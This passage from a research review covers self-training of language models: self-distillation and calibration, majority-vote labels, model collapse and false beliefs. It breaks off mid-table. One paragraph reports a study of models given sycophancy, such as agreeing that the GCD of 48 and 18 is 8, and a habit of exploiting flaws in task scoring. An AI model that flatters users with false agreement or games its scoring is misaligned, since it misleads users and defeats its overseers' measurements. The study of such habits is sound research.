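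Ma and colleagues explain this with a proof that the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one correct response. But any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, so training allows the model's responses to become less varied but doesn't require it. Training also doesn't reward the model for being uncertain, so the reward doesn't stop it from becoming just as certain of its wrong answers to new problems.

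At least one result points in the other direction. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), fine-tuning a small Qwen model on its own correct reasoning restored good calibration after reinforcement learning had damaged it. The training data also included tasks in which the model evaluated answers, so the improvement may have come from those rather than from the reasoning. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that training on self-generated reasoning produces overconfidence.

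### Self-distillation and the loss of doubt

In some newer methods, known as self-distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" that is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution. The student is given only the question and learns to match the teacher's predictions. The extra information resembles the hints in STaR.

A teacher that has seen the solution has good reason for confidence, but the student may copy that confidence without the information behind it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested this by having models state their confidence after reasoning. On science questions, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence from 89.7% to 97.2%. Its accuracy rose much more, from 31.0% to 49.1%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 58.7 to 48.1 points. By this measure, overconfidence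 became slightly less severe, although Zhang and colleagues write that such training makes it worse.

Their evidence on ranking is more worrying, at least for one model. On tasks that involved using software tools, the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085. The model's average stated confidence was 99.6%, so most pairs were probably tied. Unlike AUROC, this measure gives no credit for ties, so the low figure does not mean that the model usually ranked wrong answers higher. The result is still bad for users, because confidence that is always near 100% doesn't help them find the model's mistakes. In Olmo-3-7B, a model from another developer, the same measure improved from 0.351 to 0.503, so the effect was not general.

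Self-distillation can also change how a model reasons. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often a model used ten words that commonly signal doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "maybe". They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1, 100 mathematics problems that it usually got wrong. It used about 183 of these words per response when working unaided, but about nine when the prompt contained a full solution. Its responses were also one-seventh as long with the solution.

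They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of each kind.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.8% | 37.9% | 92.2% |
| Correct responses written unaided | 51.0% | 40.0% | 90.9% |
| Correct responses written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 65.5% |

Every training response ended in the right answer, so a filter that checks answers would have accepted all of them. The model's unaided reasoning did little harm, but the reasoning it wrote with the solution in view did much more, presumably because it taught the model to proceed as if it already had the answer. A model trained this way is less likely to stop and reconsider after an early mistake.

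The comparison does not isolate the effect of doubt, because the two sets of responses also differed greatly in length. Kim and colleagues tested that effect more directly by penalising the ten words during ordinary reinforcement learning with gold labels. Accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt contributes to the loss of accuracy, although the penalty also shortened the responses.

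A model can sometimes express less doubt without becoming much less accurate. With Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of words expressing doubt, while accuracy on the AIME problems stayed fairly stable. In earlier research on chemistry questions, self-distillation made answers shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between the chemistry and mathematics results to the variety of problems. The chemistry set contained only six main types of problem, and the test used the same types, so a model could learn a direct method for each. The mathematics training covered about 14,000 distinct problems and the test used new ones, on which a model is more likely to start with a wrong approach and need to change it.

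The loss of doubt can also build on itself. If the teacher slowly follows the student, a student that has learned to sound certain turns into a teacher that sounds even more certain. Kim and colleagues got better results with a fixed teacher. Updating the teacher by even 5% at a time shortened the responses further and lowered accuracy.

These experiments counted words and right answers but didn't measure calibration, so they don't show that the model became surer of its final answers. They may be more relevant to the third sense of entrenchment, resistance to correction, since a model that rarely reconsiders has fewer chances to correct itself while reasoning.

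### Remedies and recalibration

Sumit and colleagues also tested training changes that might prevent overconfidence. Truncated cross-entropy ignores tokens that the model already predicts with more than 90% probability, and focal loss gives such tokens less weight. An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Training | Confidence minus accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy on the most confident fifth |
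|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.800 |
| One pass per round | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.844 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.831 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.831 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.908 |
| Two exact samples per question | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.883 |
| Half reference answers | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.881 |

None of the changes gave both good calibration and a clearly better ranking. A single pass, truncated cross-entropy and the entropy bonus kept confidence close to accuracy, but their gains in AUROC could be due to chance. Focal loss and using two samples improved the ranking but left the model underconfident. Focal loss may have helped mainly by weakening the training, since its AUROC was not reliably higher than with two passes on half of the answers.

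Too much or too little overall confidence is fairly easy to fix afterwards. Researchers can fit a new temperature after each round if they have gold labels for some questions. Sumit and colleagues did almost as well without labels by choosing the temperature that returns the model's average entropy to that of the calibrated starting model. For focal loss, this reduced calibration error from 0.147 to 0.094, compared with 0.091 using labels, and preserved the better ranking. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on reference answers, the error fell from 0.247 to 0.057.

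Matching the old entropy makes sense only if the model should be about as uncertain as before. That was true in this loop, where accuracy hardly changed. The same method would tend to leave the model underconfident if training raised accuracy from 31% to 49%, as self-distillation did on the science questions, and would leave it overconfident if accuracy collapsed.

The timing of recalibration also matters. Huang, Li and colleagues compared calibrating before the rounds of revision, after each round and once at the end, and found that calibrating at the end gave the lowest error. A temperature that suits the original model can be wrong for the model after the rounds of revision. In their abstract, they favour calibrating after each round, but their results do not support this.

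Another approach is to train the model to state a suitable confidence. Ma and colleagues found that combining rewards for accuracy and calibration tends to reduce accuracy, so they applied one reward to the reasoning and a separate one to the stated confidence. On average across five mathematics benchmarks, the trained model had a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original Qwen3-8B, and matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. Yeom and colleagues kept STaR's wrong answers and trained the model to say "no" when asked whether they were correct. This improved AUROC over plain STaR in all six models, but calibration error rose in the smallest model of each family.

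Both methods need gold labels. Without them, the majority vote can serve as the label, but treating the most common answer as correct teaches the model to be fully confident in that answer, even if it is wrong. In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared this with a softer target, in which an answer that appears in 40% of samples should get a stated confidence of 40%. They trained Qwen3-4B on 200 factual questions. Before training, the model got about 9% of them right but stated an average confidence of 96%. Its calibration error fell from 0.859 to only 0.836 with majority labels, but to 0.155 with the softer target.

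The softer target can fail if the model's answers change during training. As the samples agree more, the confidence target rises, and the model may end up giving the same wrong answer every time with nearly 100% confidence. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by taking the targets from a stored record of the model's answers. The record starts with the original model's answers and moves only 1% of the way towards the new ones after each pass.

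This method works to the extent that agreement among samples indicates accuracy, so it helps least with false beliefs. If a model gives a false answer in 90% of its samples, the softer target teaches it to be 90% confident in that answer. The remedy in *The Illusion of Certainty* instead sets the target to the share of samples that pass an external check, which here would be at most 10%. Temperature scaling would not help much either. It can lower confidence across a batch until the average matches the model's accuracy, but it never changes which answer the model ranks highest, so a model that favours 1913 for the Harrow Bridge will still favour it.

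## Why do models often improve when many of their labels are wrong?

Training on majority-vote labels can lift a model's accuracy above that of a vote among the original model's answers. On MATH-500, a vote among 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 66.4% of the time before training with TTRL and 85.2% afterwards. This could not happen if majority voting only strengthened the answer a model already favours on each question. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains the improvement by looking at whole batches of questions instead of single ones. A model learns from many questions at once, and the errors in their labels can largely cancel out.

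### Many questions, one update

At each step of reinforcement learning, the training program computes a gradient for each question in the batch and uses the sum of these gradients to update the parameters that all the questions share. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, with 256 questions per step and 16 responses to each question. At the start, about two thirds of the majority answers were wrong.

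They measured how much of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question's own gradient. In batches of 64 or more questions, the share was under 1% for all three models. These shares understate the effect because the measure behaves like a squared distance. When they made the step ten times smaller, the measured change became about a hundred times smaller. A share of 0.4% is therefore about 6% of the distance moved. The rest of the batch still clearly accounts for most of the change, though less so in small batches. With eight questions, the question's own share was between 3% and 30%.

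The other questions in a batch therefore mostly determine how training changes the model's answers to a question with a wrong label. In the first batch, Wilson and colleagues examined 76 questions on which the vote was wrong but at least one response was right. By their estimate, the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them. The other questions contributed about ten times as much to this change as the question's own gradient did, and almost exactly as much as they would have with gold labels.

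The model also improves on questions outside the training set. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, whereas resampling alone would have corrected about five. Three of the other 68 went from right to wrong. These are small numbers, but majority accuracy over all 134 problems rose from 50% to 59%, which is more than chance would explain.

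### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority votes with the update that gold labels would have produced from the same responses. They split the first into two parts:

*G*(vote) = (1 − β) *G*(gold) + *E*,

where *E* is at right angles to *G*(gold). The shrinkage, β, is the part of the gold update that voting fails to deliver. The misdirection is the length of *E* divided by the length of *G*(gold). Shrinkage alone only slows learning down, while misdirection sends the model somewhere else.

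For example, suppose that each of 100 correctly labelled questions would move a model one unit east, so the gold update is 100 units east. Then suppose 40 of the questions get wrong labels, and each of these moves the model half a unit east and two units either north or south. The eastward part of the update shrinks by 20%, to 80 units. If the errors go north or south at random, they mostly cancel, typically leaving about 2√40, or 13, units north or south. The update then points about 9° away from east. If all 40 errors go north, they add up to 80 units, and the update points 45° away from east.

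A larger batch helps only when the errors are random. With 10,000 questions and 4,000 wrong labels, random errors turn the update by about 1°, while shared errors still turn it by 45°.

The general rule depends on the average cosine between pairs of vectors, ρ. A cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. The sum of *B* vectors with typical length *s* has the squared length

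*B* *s*² (1 + (*B* − 1)ρ).

The length of the sum grows with the square root of *B* if ρ is zero, and in proportion to *B* if ρ is positive and *B* is well above 1/ρ. At the start of training, ρ was about 0.022 for gold gradients on questions where the majority answer was right, so their shared direction should dominate in batches of more than about 50. For the errors from voting, ρ was at most 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward. After 20 steps, the voting update delivered 98% of the gold update and pointed 14° away from it.

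### Random errors and shared errors

To separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their structure, Wilson and colleagues took gold rewards for one set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flipped some of them. In one version, they flipped rewards at random. In the other, they marked the longest right responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as right, so that the errors favoured shorter responses on every question. The table gives the cosine between each resulting update and the gold update, corrected for sampling noise. The correction can push an estimate slightly above 1.

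| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

A short calculation explains the middle column. If a program flips each reward *r* with probability ε, the expected reward is (1 − ε)*r* + ε(1 − *r*), which equals (1 − 2ε)*r* + ε. Training subtracts the average reward for each question, which removes the final ε, so the expected update is the gold update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Flipping 20% of the rewards shortens the update to 60% of its length without changing its direction. Under the length rule, the same number of errors nearly eliminates the signal, and at 30% the model moves slightly away from the gold direction.

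Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of a model trained on majority votes. One term in the bound is the share of questions with a wrong majority. The bound describes how much harm wrong majorities could do, but the flipping experiment suggests that scattered errors usually do much less.

Many rewards can also be right when the label is wrong. Suppose that, among 16 responses, one wrong answer appears five times, the right answer three times and eight other wrong answers once each. The vote picks a false label, but the eight other wrong answers still correctly get no reward, so half the rewards are right. *TRUER* (2026) calls this the "lucky hit" effect of TTRL. On the questions that Wilson and colleagues analysed for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, voting gave the wrong reward to only 7.5% of responses. The effect disappears when a model concentrates on one false answer. If 13 of the 16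 responses give the same wrong answer and three are right, all 16 rewards are wrong.

The main comparison also leaves out the questions where a false belief would be strongest. Wilson and colleagues excluded questions where none of the 16 responses was right, because gold labels give no signal on them. They excluded 92 of the 256 questions in the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, and judging by the batch's other figures, the model had failed every attempt on all 92. When they put these questions back, misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The corrected cosine stayed close to 1, at 0.985, so even these errors did not seem to share much of a direction.

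### Gains that cancellation cannot explain

In the run that He and colleagues began with 32 wrong majority answers, almost every label was wrong, and the model's answers to the training questions stayed wrong. Yet its scores rose on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

A smaller experiment trained the model on one problem at a time, using six problems on which the response with the highest certainty reward was mostly wrong. The model then correctly answered two other problems that it had originally got wrong. These were favourable test cases because they were the two that the model had corrected when it trained on them directly, so the right answers were evidently easy for it to learn.

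When there is only one question, errors cannot cancel across questions, so the gradient from a wrongly answered problem must contain something useful for other problems, such as a habit of working in steps or of finishing with an answer in the required format. Formatting may matter a good deal for untrained base models. When Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with gold labels, the share of responses with an answer that their program could read rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight training steps. Unreadable answers earn no reward with either kind of label, so some of the agreement between the two updates may come from learning the format. Formatting is unlikely to explain all of the agreement, since the updates also agreed for two Llama models that had already learned to follow instructions.

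*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that wrong labels do damage. Earlier researchers had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own wrong answers and reported results nearly as good as with gold labels. Zhu and Kang checked those labels with GPT-5 Pro and by hand, and found that at least 16% were correct. They removed these and trained the model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy was 8–10% lower than after training on correct labels, and no better than when they rewarded it only for putting its answer in a box.

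When given several attempts at each problem, the model also solved fewer problems than it had before training. During training, it earned rewards about two and a half times as often as a model trained on correct labels, because the false labels were answers it already tended to give. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop".

These labels were all wrong, so they are a harsher test than majority voting, in which a third or more of the labels may be right. But accuracy also fell by 1.5% when only one label in ten was wrong, and by more as the proportion grew. If errors specific to individual questions only slowed learning, longer training should have recovered the lost accuracy, yet Zhu and Kang saw no further improvement after three passes through the data. Their results are hard to reconcile with a strong claim that only shared errors matter.

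### Short runs and repeated questions

The training runs in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* lasted 26 steps, with 256 questions per step. That is less than a quarter of the 29,000 available questions, so the model probably saw each question at most once. The theorem about majority votes treats each question separately and describes rehearsal, where the same question returns many times. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to.

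Even these short runs show signs of entrenchment, here meaning that wrong answers became more probable. During training on majority votes, the gap between how often responses matched the majority and how often they were right grew from 9 to 15 percentage points, while with gold labels it stayed at 9 or 10. Performance on MATH-500 after 20 steps differed similarly between the two kinds of training.

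| Gain on MATH-500 after 20 steps | Majority votes | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Accuracy of a vote among 64 answers | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

Training on majority-vote labels raised the accuracy of single answers almost as much as training on gold labels, but it raised majority-vote accuracy only about a quarter as much. It mostly taught the model to give its favoured answer more consistently, while gold labels more often changed which answer it favoured. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not clearly close the gap, so random errors within each batch are probably not the cause of it.

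Errors could instead build up from one step to the next. Over nine steps, Wilson and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.03 between the errors at different steps, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for gold gradients. The total error grew slightly faster than a random walk, roughly as the number of steps to the power of 0.59, compared with 0.54 when the same errors were given random signs. By the rule for sums of vectors, at a cosine of 0.03 the shared part of the error would outgrow the random part after about 33 steps. It would still be perhaps a tenth to a fifth the size of the accumulated gold signal if nothing else changed. But these are short extrapolations from one model, and the collapses described earlier often came after hundreds of steps.

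Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when training repeats the same questions and errors accumulate, and they recommend fresh and varied questions. The experiment by He and colleagues seems to show the opposite, because the model stayed stable when trained on small sets of questions and collapsed on large ones. It saw each question about 600 times in the smallest set (32 questions) and about once in the largest (16,384). The difference between 32 and 512 questions appeared in all three runs at each size.

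The two findings concern different kinds of damage. The collapse on large sets seems to come from habits that make the model's responses agree whatever the question. Such a habit is rewarded on every question, so it counts as a shared error, and a larger set doesn't protect against it. A small set gives these habits less chance to develop, but any false answers in it stay false. Repeating a small set many times may therefore be safer for the model's general ability but more likely to entrench particular false beliefs.

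### False beliefs as shared errors

Wilson and colleagues used only mathematics problems for their gradient measurements and training runs. Algebra slips tend to differ from problem to problem, so they are unlikely to push the model in a common direction. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where errors recur across questions, as with widely shared misconceptions.

A false belief, as defined earlier, is consistent across wordings and affects related tasks, so it closely resembles a shared error. A model that rounds 54.5 to 55 in Python will make the same mistake with 12.5 or 86.5. If a batch contains 20 such questions, their wrong labels will all reinforce the school rule. By contrast, a single question about the Harrow Bridge would hardly affect a batch of 256. But if the training set has many versions of the question about the bridge's date, and also questions about how old it was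 in 1950, the errors will again reinforce each other.

Training on the other questions in a batch may also help less with factual questions than with mathematics. A model that learns to check its algebra on one problem can do the same on another, but practicing on questions about other bridges won't teach it when a particular bridge opened. This may be part of why TTRL improved scores on mathematics but slightly lowered them on the science questions in GPQA.

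Ordinary training on text does not necessarily remove such errors beforehand. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on problems that each appeared once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the right solution. When every error of a given type followed the same false rule, the right solution got 49%, so the model did not favor it. With a differently designed false rule, the right solution got 56%, so a model can still slightly favor the right solution when the errors are consistent.

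Nobody seems to have measured the gradients for a batch of questions that share a misconception. The nearest direct test is in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), which gave models various bad habits, then trained them with methods that reward consistency without using gold labels. One habit was sycophancy, such as agreeing when asked to confirm that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, although it is 6. Five methods that train on model-written labels reduced sycophancy in only 25% of runs, but they reduced a more erratic habit, exploiting flaws in how tasks are scored, in 63%.

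Selection again seems to matter. Training on one unselected response per question left sycophancy about the same, while training on the most confident of three raised it by 4.2 percentage points. But the results only partly fit the idea of shared errors. Another group of models had learned a false rule linking restaurant reviews that mention "ambiance" to certain scores, and the consistency methods weakened this rule about as often as they strengthened it. Sycophancy also barely increased in models that developers had already trained to follow instructions.

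Labels made without outside information can also follow the wrong concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods for getting a model to sort political claims into true and false. Most methods that used no gold labels sorted the claims by political leaning instead. Training on such labels would push the model in the same wrong direction on every claim.

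*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) also reports encouraging results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Its method searches for a consistent set of true-or-false labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. A model with 70 billion parameters did about as well with these labels as with gold labels, and one with 8 billion did moderately worse. The larger model apparently had enough information to tell truth from popular error, even though its accuracy was close to chance when asked directly. However, the method considers many questions together and can revise a label that fits badly with the rest, whereas a majority vote on each question would keep the popular error.

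## What happens when later models learn from model-written text?

In the self-training loops described so far, developers chose the questions and decided which answers to train on. Models also learn from model-written text that nobody selected for the purpose. Sumit and colleagues point out that any model trained on recent web text does this by accident. A false claim could then pass from one model to the next even if no vote or reward had selected it. Most research on training with model-written text concerns model collapse, in which models trained this way over generations lose variety and eventually quality. This research provides more evidence about how models lose true facts than about how they acquire false claims.

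### How a rare fact disappears

Suppose one sentence in a corpus of 1,000 gives the opening date of the Harrow Bridge. A model learns the corpus perfectly, so each sentence it writes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that one. The model then writes a new corpus of 1,000 sentences, and the next model learns only from this new corpus.

If a sentence has probability π, the chance that it is missing from *n* sampled sentences is (1 − π)ⁿ. Here that is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If the date is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero and never writes it, so no later model can learn it. If the date appears twice, its probability doubles, but it could still disappear in any later generation.

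| Generations | Chance that a fact with one mention is gone | Chance that a fact with ten mentions is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

A false claim mentioned only once is as likely to vanish as a true one. But luck can also replace a true claim with a false one. Suppose each corpus has ten sentences about the bridge's date, and in the first corpus seven give the correct date, 1931, and three give 1913. Eventually only one date will survive, and the chance that it is the false one equals its starting share, 30%. On average, it takes about a dozen generations for one date to disappear.

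Real corpora are much larger, which slows the process. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) conclude that forgetting takes a long time in simple distributions when each generation has many samples. Real models also learn imperfectly, so they can lose a fact that is still in their training data.

### The dispute over model collapse

Model collapse became widely known in 2024, when Shumailov and colleagues published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. According to *RAG Collapse* (2026), they showed that language models trained on their own output can become much less varied and eventually produce text unlike the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that this depends on discarding the original data. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that the drift stays within a fixed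 bound if developers add model-written text to the human-written text instead of replacing it.

Both results hold up in a recent replication. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) used OPT-125m, a very small model, and started each generation from the same pre-trained weights. It measured perplexity, where a score of 47 means that predicting each token is about as hard as guessing among 47 equally likely ones. After ten generations of training only on model-written text, perplexity on human text had risen from 47 to 102, and the training corpus had kept 59% of its rare words. When half of each corpus was fresh human text, perplexity levelled off at 52, and 89% of the rare words survived. In an even simpler model, which predicts each word mainly from the two before it, all the rare words survived when every generation also trained on all the earlier corpora.

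OPT-125m kept more of its rare words than the 33% that random sampling alone would have left. Le suggests that the pre-trained weights restored some of the lost words. A fact that drops out of a corpus can return if the next model has learned it from another source, but the models in the bridge example had not.

The current dispute is largely about which conditions are realistic. In a 2026 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that unrealistic assumptions and competing definitions of collapse distract from real threats. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, also find the evidence fragmented, partly because researchers measure collapse in different ways. *Break Step* (2026) traces some of the fastest collapses to a technical detail, reusing the same random draws in every generation. Seven models lost diversity under this procedure but kept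 it when the draws were independent. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves for a simplified model that collapse is unavoidable without outside intervention, and that gradually reducing the share of real data fails in the long run. Collapse therefore looks like a real problem when models train only on model-written text, but one that a steady supply of human text can largely prevent.

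A steady supply of human text is a weaker defence against false beliefs. Keeping the original text also keeps its errors, although outside answers can at least make a model less confident, as reference answers did in the loop that Sumit and colleagues ran. Filtering by the model's own confidence seems even less promising. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* shows that such a filter can work in theory, but when Le kept the half of the text to which OPT-125m assigned the highest probability, 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% for a random half. Le's filter may differ in important ways from the one in the theoretical paper, but a falsehood that the model holds confidently should pass either of them.

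### Losing a true fact and gaining a false one

A model that has lost the bridge's opening date will probably still give one when asked. It might answer 1925 the first time and 1940 the next, which would be arbitrary errors rather than a false belief. A false belief could form if one of these guesses entered the next corpus and later models learned to repeat it.

*ForTIFAI* (2025) illustrates how a new falsehood can arise. After writing a wrong word, a model must continue from it and may produce a coherent but untrue story. In one example, the meaning of a passage about the basketball player Michael Jordan's gambling changed quickly over six stages of recursive training.

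The usual measures of collapse cannot distinguish a lost fact from a new falsehood. Perplexity rises in both cases, and diversity can fall while every remaining sentence is true. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained models on logical expressions, whose correctness a program can check, and found that the output stayed correct while becoming less varied.

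Benchmark accuracy comes closer to measuring knowledge. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, much larger than those in most collapse experiments. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens of text and then continued pre-training on them. The table shows the results when the model wrote without a prompt. Natural Questions is a benchmark of factual questions.

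| Model | Average score on six benchmarks | Natural Questions | Perplexity on the original corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 59.9 → 58.6 | 29.0 → 26.0 | 11.0 → 11.8 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 65.3 → 63.6 | 34.5 → 33.0 | 9.6 → 10.2 |

Prompting the model with the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document gave similar results. The decline was small but consistent, and it did not occur when the models trained on real text. After one round on a billion tokens from an existing corpus, the smaller model's average rose to 60.6 and the larger model's stayed at 65.3. Keeping only text with low or medium perplexity prevented nearly all of the smaller model's decline in the first round, but brought no improvement.

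Nakamura and colleagues conclude that self-training improves models only when people build outside information into the process. That is hard to reconcile with the gains from majority voting, unless the choice of questions counts as outside information. Their results also don't show whether the lost answers were replaced by arbitrary errors or consistent ones.

### When a slant grows

Model-written text can also shift later models in a consistent direction even when it contains nothing false. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, studied loops in which a model's output affects who uses it, and therefore what data it is trained on next. They had Llama 3.1 8B continue news articles and trained it on the results. In each generation, they reduced the share of left-leaning articles, as if readers on the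 left were leaving the service. They then tested the model on a balanced set of 1,000 articles.

Over three generations, the share of continuations that a classifier judged right-leaning rose from 56% to 71%. Training on real articles in the same changing proportions raised it only to 60%, so most of the increase came from the model-written text. The effect was smaller when each generation started again from the original model, with shares of 65% and 61%. Adding all the earlier data, including the original articles, slowed the growth of the bias but did not reverse it.

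The bias did not grow on every measure. In mathematics, the gap between the model's accuracy on easy and hard problems narrowed, but largely because the model performed worse overall.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) also found in *Bias Amplification* that a right-leaning bias kept growing when they used methods that reduced model collapse. These results show that a model's outputs can stay varied while their political slant grows. A political slant is not a false belief, but if a falsehood spread in the same way, protecting against collapse might not stop it.

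### Questions that models write about documents

Developers also use models to turn documents into training data. A model reads part of a document, writes questions about it and answers them, and another model trains on the question-answer pairs. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) examined this process on a paper about the method, a set of long medical records and a set of research papers.

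The questions covered the text unevenly. Even after about 65,000 questions and other exchanges, the model had never used 14% to 25% of the text in the medical records to support an answer, while it had returned to other passages many times. Facts in those unused passages are missing from the training data.

New falsehoods can enter at the same stage. For the medical records, 10% of the exchanges that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote had no reliable support in the text, compared with 3% for a 32-billion-parameter version. For the paper about the method, the rates were 13% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one.

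The process also amplifies material that merely looks important. Alimaskina and colleagues inserted a fragment at regular intervals in each document. It resembled badly cleaned web code and contained invented names, identifiers and numerical claims. Averaged over six models, between 53% and 85% of the questions were then about the fragment, depending on the collection. Assigning each question to a particular sentence in advance reduced this to between 17% and 53%.

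An error in a heading or a table might therefore generate far more training examples than a correct statement in an ordinary paragraph. A model trained on them would see the error in many wordings, which could plausibly produce a false belief. Alimaskina and colleagues measured the generated data but did not train a model on it, so their results do not show how much of it a model would come to believe.

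### Following false claims from one model to the next

No study so far seems to have counted how many of a model's existing false claims survive when several generations are trained on its text. Le's second experiment comes closest. He invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained OPT-125m on sentences about where they lived. Between generations, each person moved with a fixed probability, so some sentences written by the previous model were out of date. The table gives averages over generations six to ten. In the first two rows, 30% of each corpus was fresh text with the current facts.

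| Training | Right answers if nobody moves | Right answers if 40% move each generation | Outdated answers if 40% move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from the pre-trained weights | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Continue from the previous model | 65% | 28% | 21% |
| Only fresh text | 55% | 53% | at most 3% |

Some of the outdated answers are probably random guesses. By the eighth generation, a person has about three former cities among the 49 wrong options, so about 6% of random wrong answers would name one of them. Guessing would therefore produce outdated answers about 6% of the time in the first row and 3% in the last, close to what Le found. The 21% in the middle row is far above the 5% that guessing would produce. Models that kept their weights between generations did carry old facts forward, and the same weights helped them when the facts stayed the same.

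Le also gives a formula for how copying turns true claims into false ones. Let φ be the chance that fresh text supplies a fact, σ the chance that copied text preserves it if the fresh text does not, and *u* the chance that the fact changes. If a share *q* of the facts is right in one generation, the share in the next is

φ + (1 − φ)σ(1 − *u*)*q*.

If copying is perfect (σ = 1) and fresh text supplies a fifth of the facts, the models eventually get every fact right, provided the facts don't change. If a tenth of the facts change in each generation, the models settle at 71% right and 29% outdated. The formula predicted accuracy well for the less common facts when each generation restarted from the pre-trained weights. Its predictions were poor for the models that kept their weights, which gave outdated answers most often.

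These falsehoods were all once true and came from accurate text. If a model invented a city and later models repeated it, Le's method would count the answers as wrong but would not show that the later models had inherited the error.

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, followed one question in more detail. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, for about 14 generations on Wikipedia text mixed with model-written continuations. The question was what two groups in ancient India jointly opposed. The original model gave a wrong answer with a probability of 0.77. When half of the training text was model-written, the model switched to the right answer in the first generation, with a probability of 0.95. By the sixth generation it had switched to a different wrong answer, whose probability reached 0.98 in the eleventh generation. When only a quarter of the text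 was model-written, the model gave the right answer for several generations and then returned to its original error, with a probability of 0.86.

This example shows that a false answer can become very probable without a vote or a reward. But it is a single question, chosen as an illustration, and the model did not train on its answers to that question. The switches back and forth look more like drift than like a belief growing stronger through rehearsal.

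In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) tracked twelve specific false claims, such as the wrong launch vehicle for a spacecraft. Four recent models wrote short articles over five rounds from material in which false accounts outnumbered correct ones three to one. In one condition, the models also received the previous round's articles, while in the other they received more outside material of the same length. By the last round, returning the articles had raised the share of articles that contained the complete false claim by 7.3 percentage points but lowered the share that endorsed it by 8.3 points. The models often repeated the claim as something somebody had said.

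None of these models trained on the articles, so the experiment measures what enters a corpus but not what a later model learns from it. A model trained on them would see the false claim more often, but with less endorsement. Liu's results cannot show whether the added repetition or the reduced endorsement would matter more.

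## Can a self-training loop correct a false belief?

In Liu's experiment, nobody compared the models' articles with the facts before passing them on. A loop that checks its training data might remove a false belief. Chauhan and colleagues tested this on false beliefs about computer code in Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model. The loop corrected some of the beliefs, but only when the answer key came from a source without the error and the model already occasionally gave the right answer. Even then, the model sometimes replaced one wrong rule with another.

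### Four false beliefs about code

| False belief | Example | False answer | True answer | False answers at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers ending in .5 round away from zero | round(54.5) in Python | 55 | 54 | 61% |
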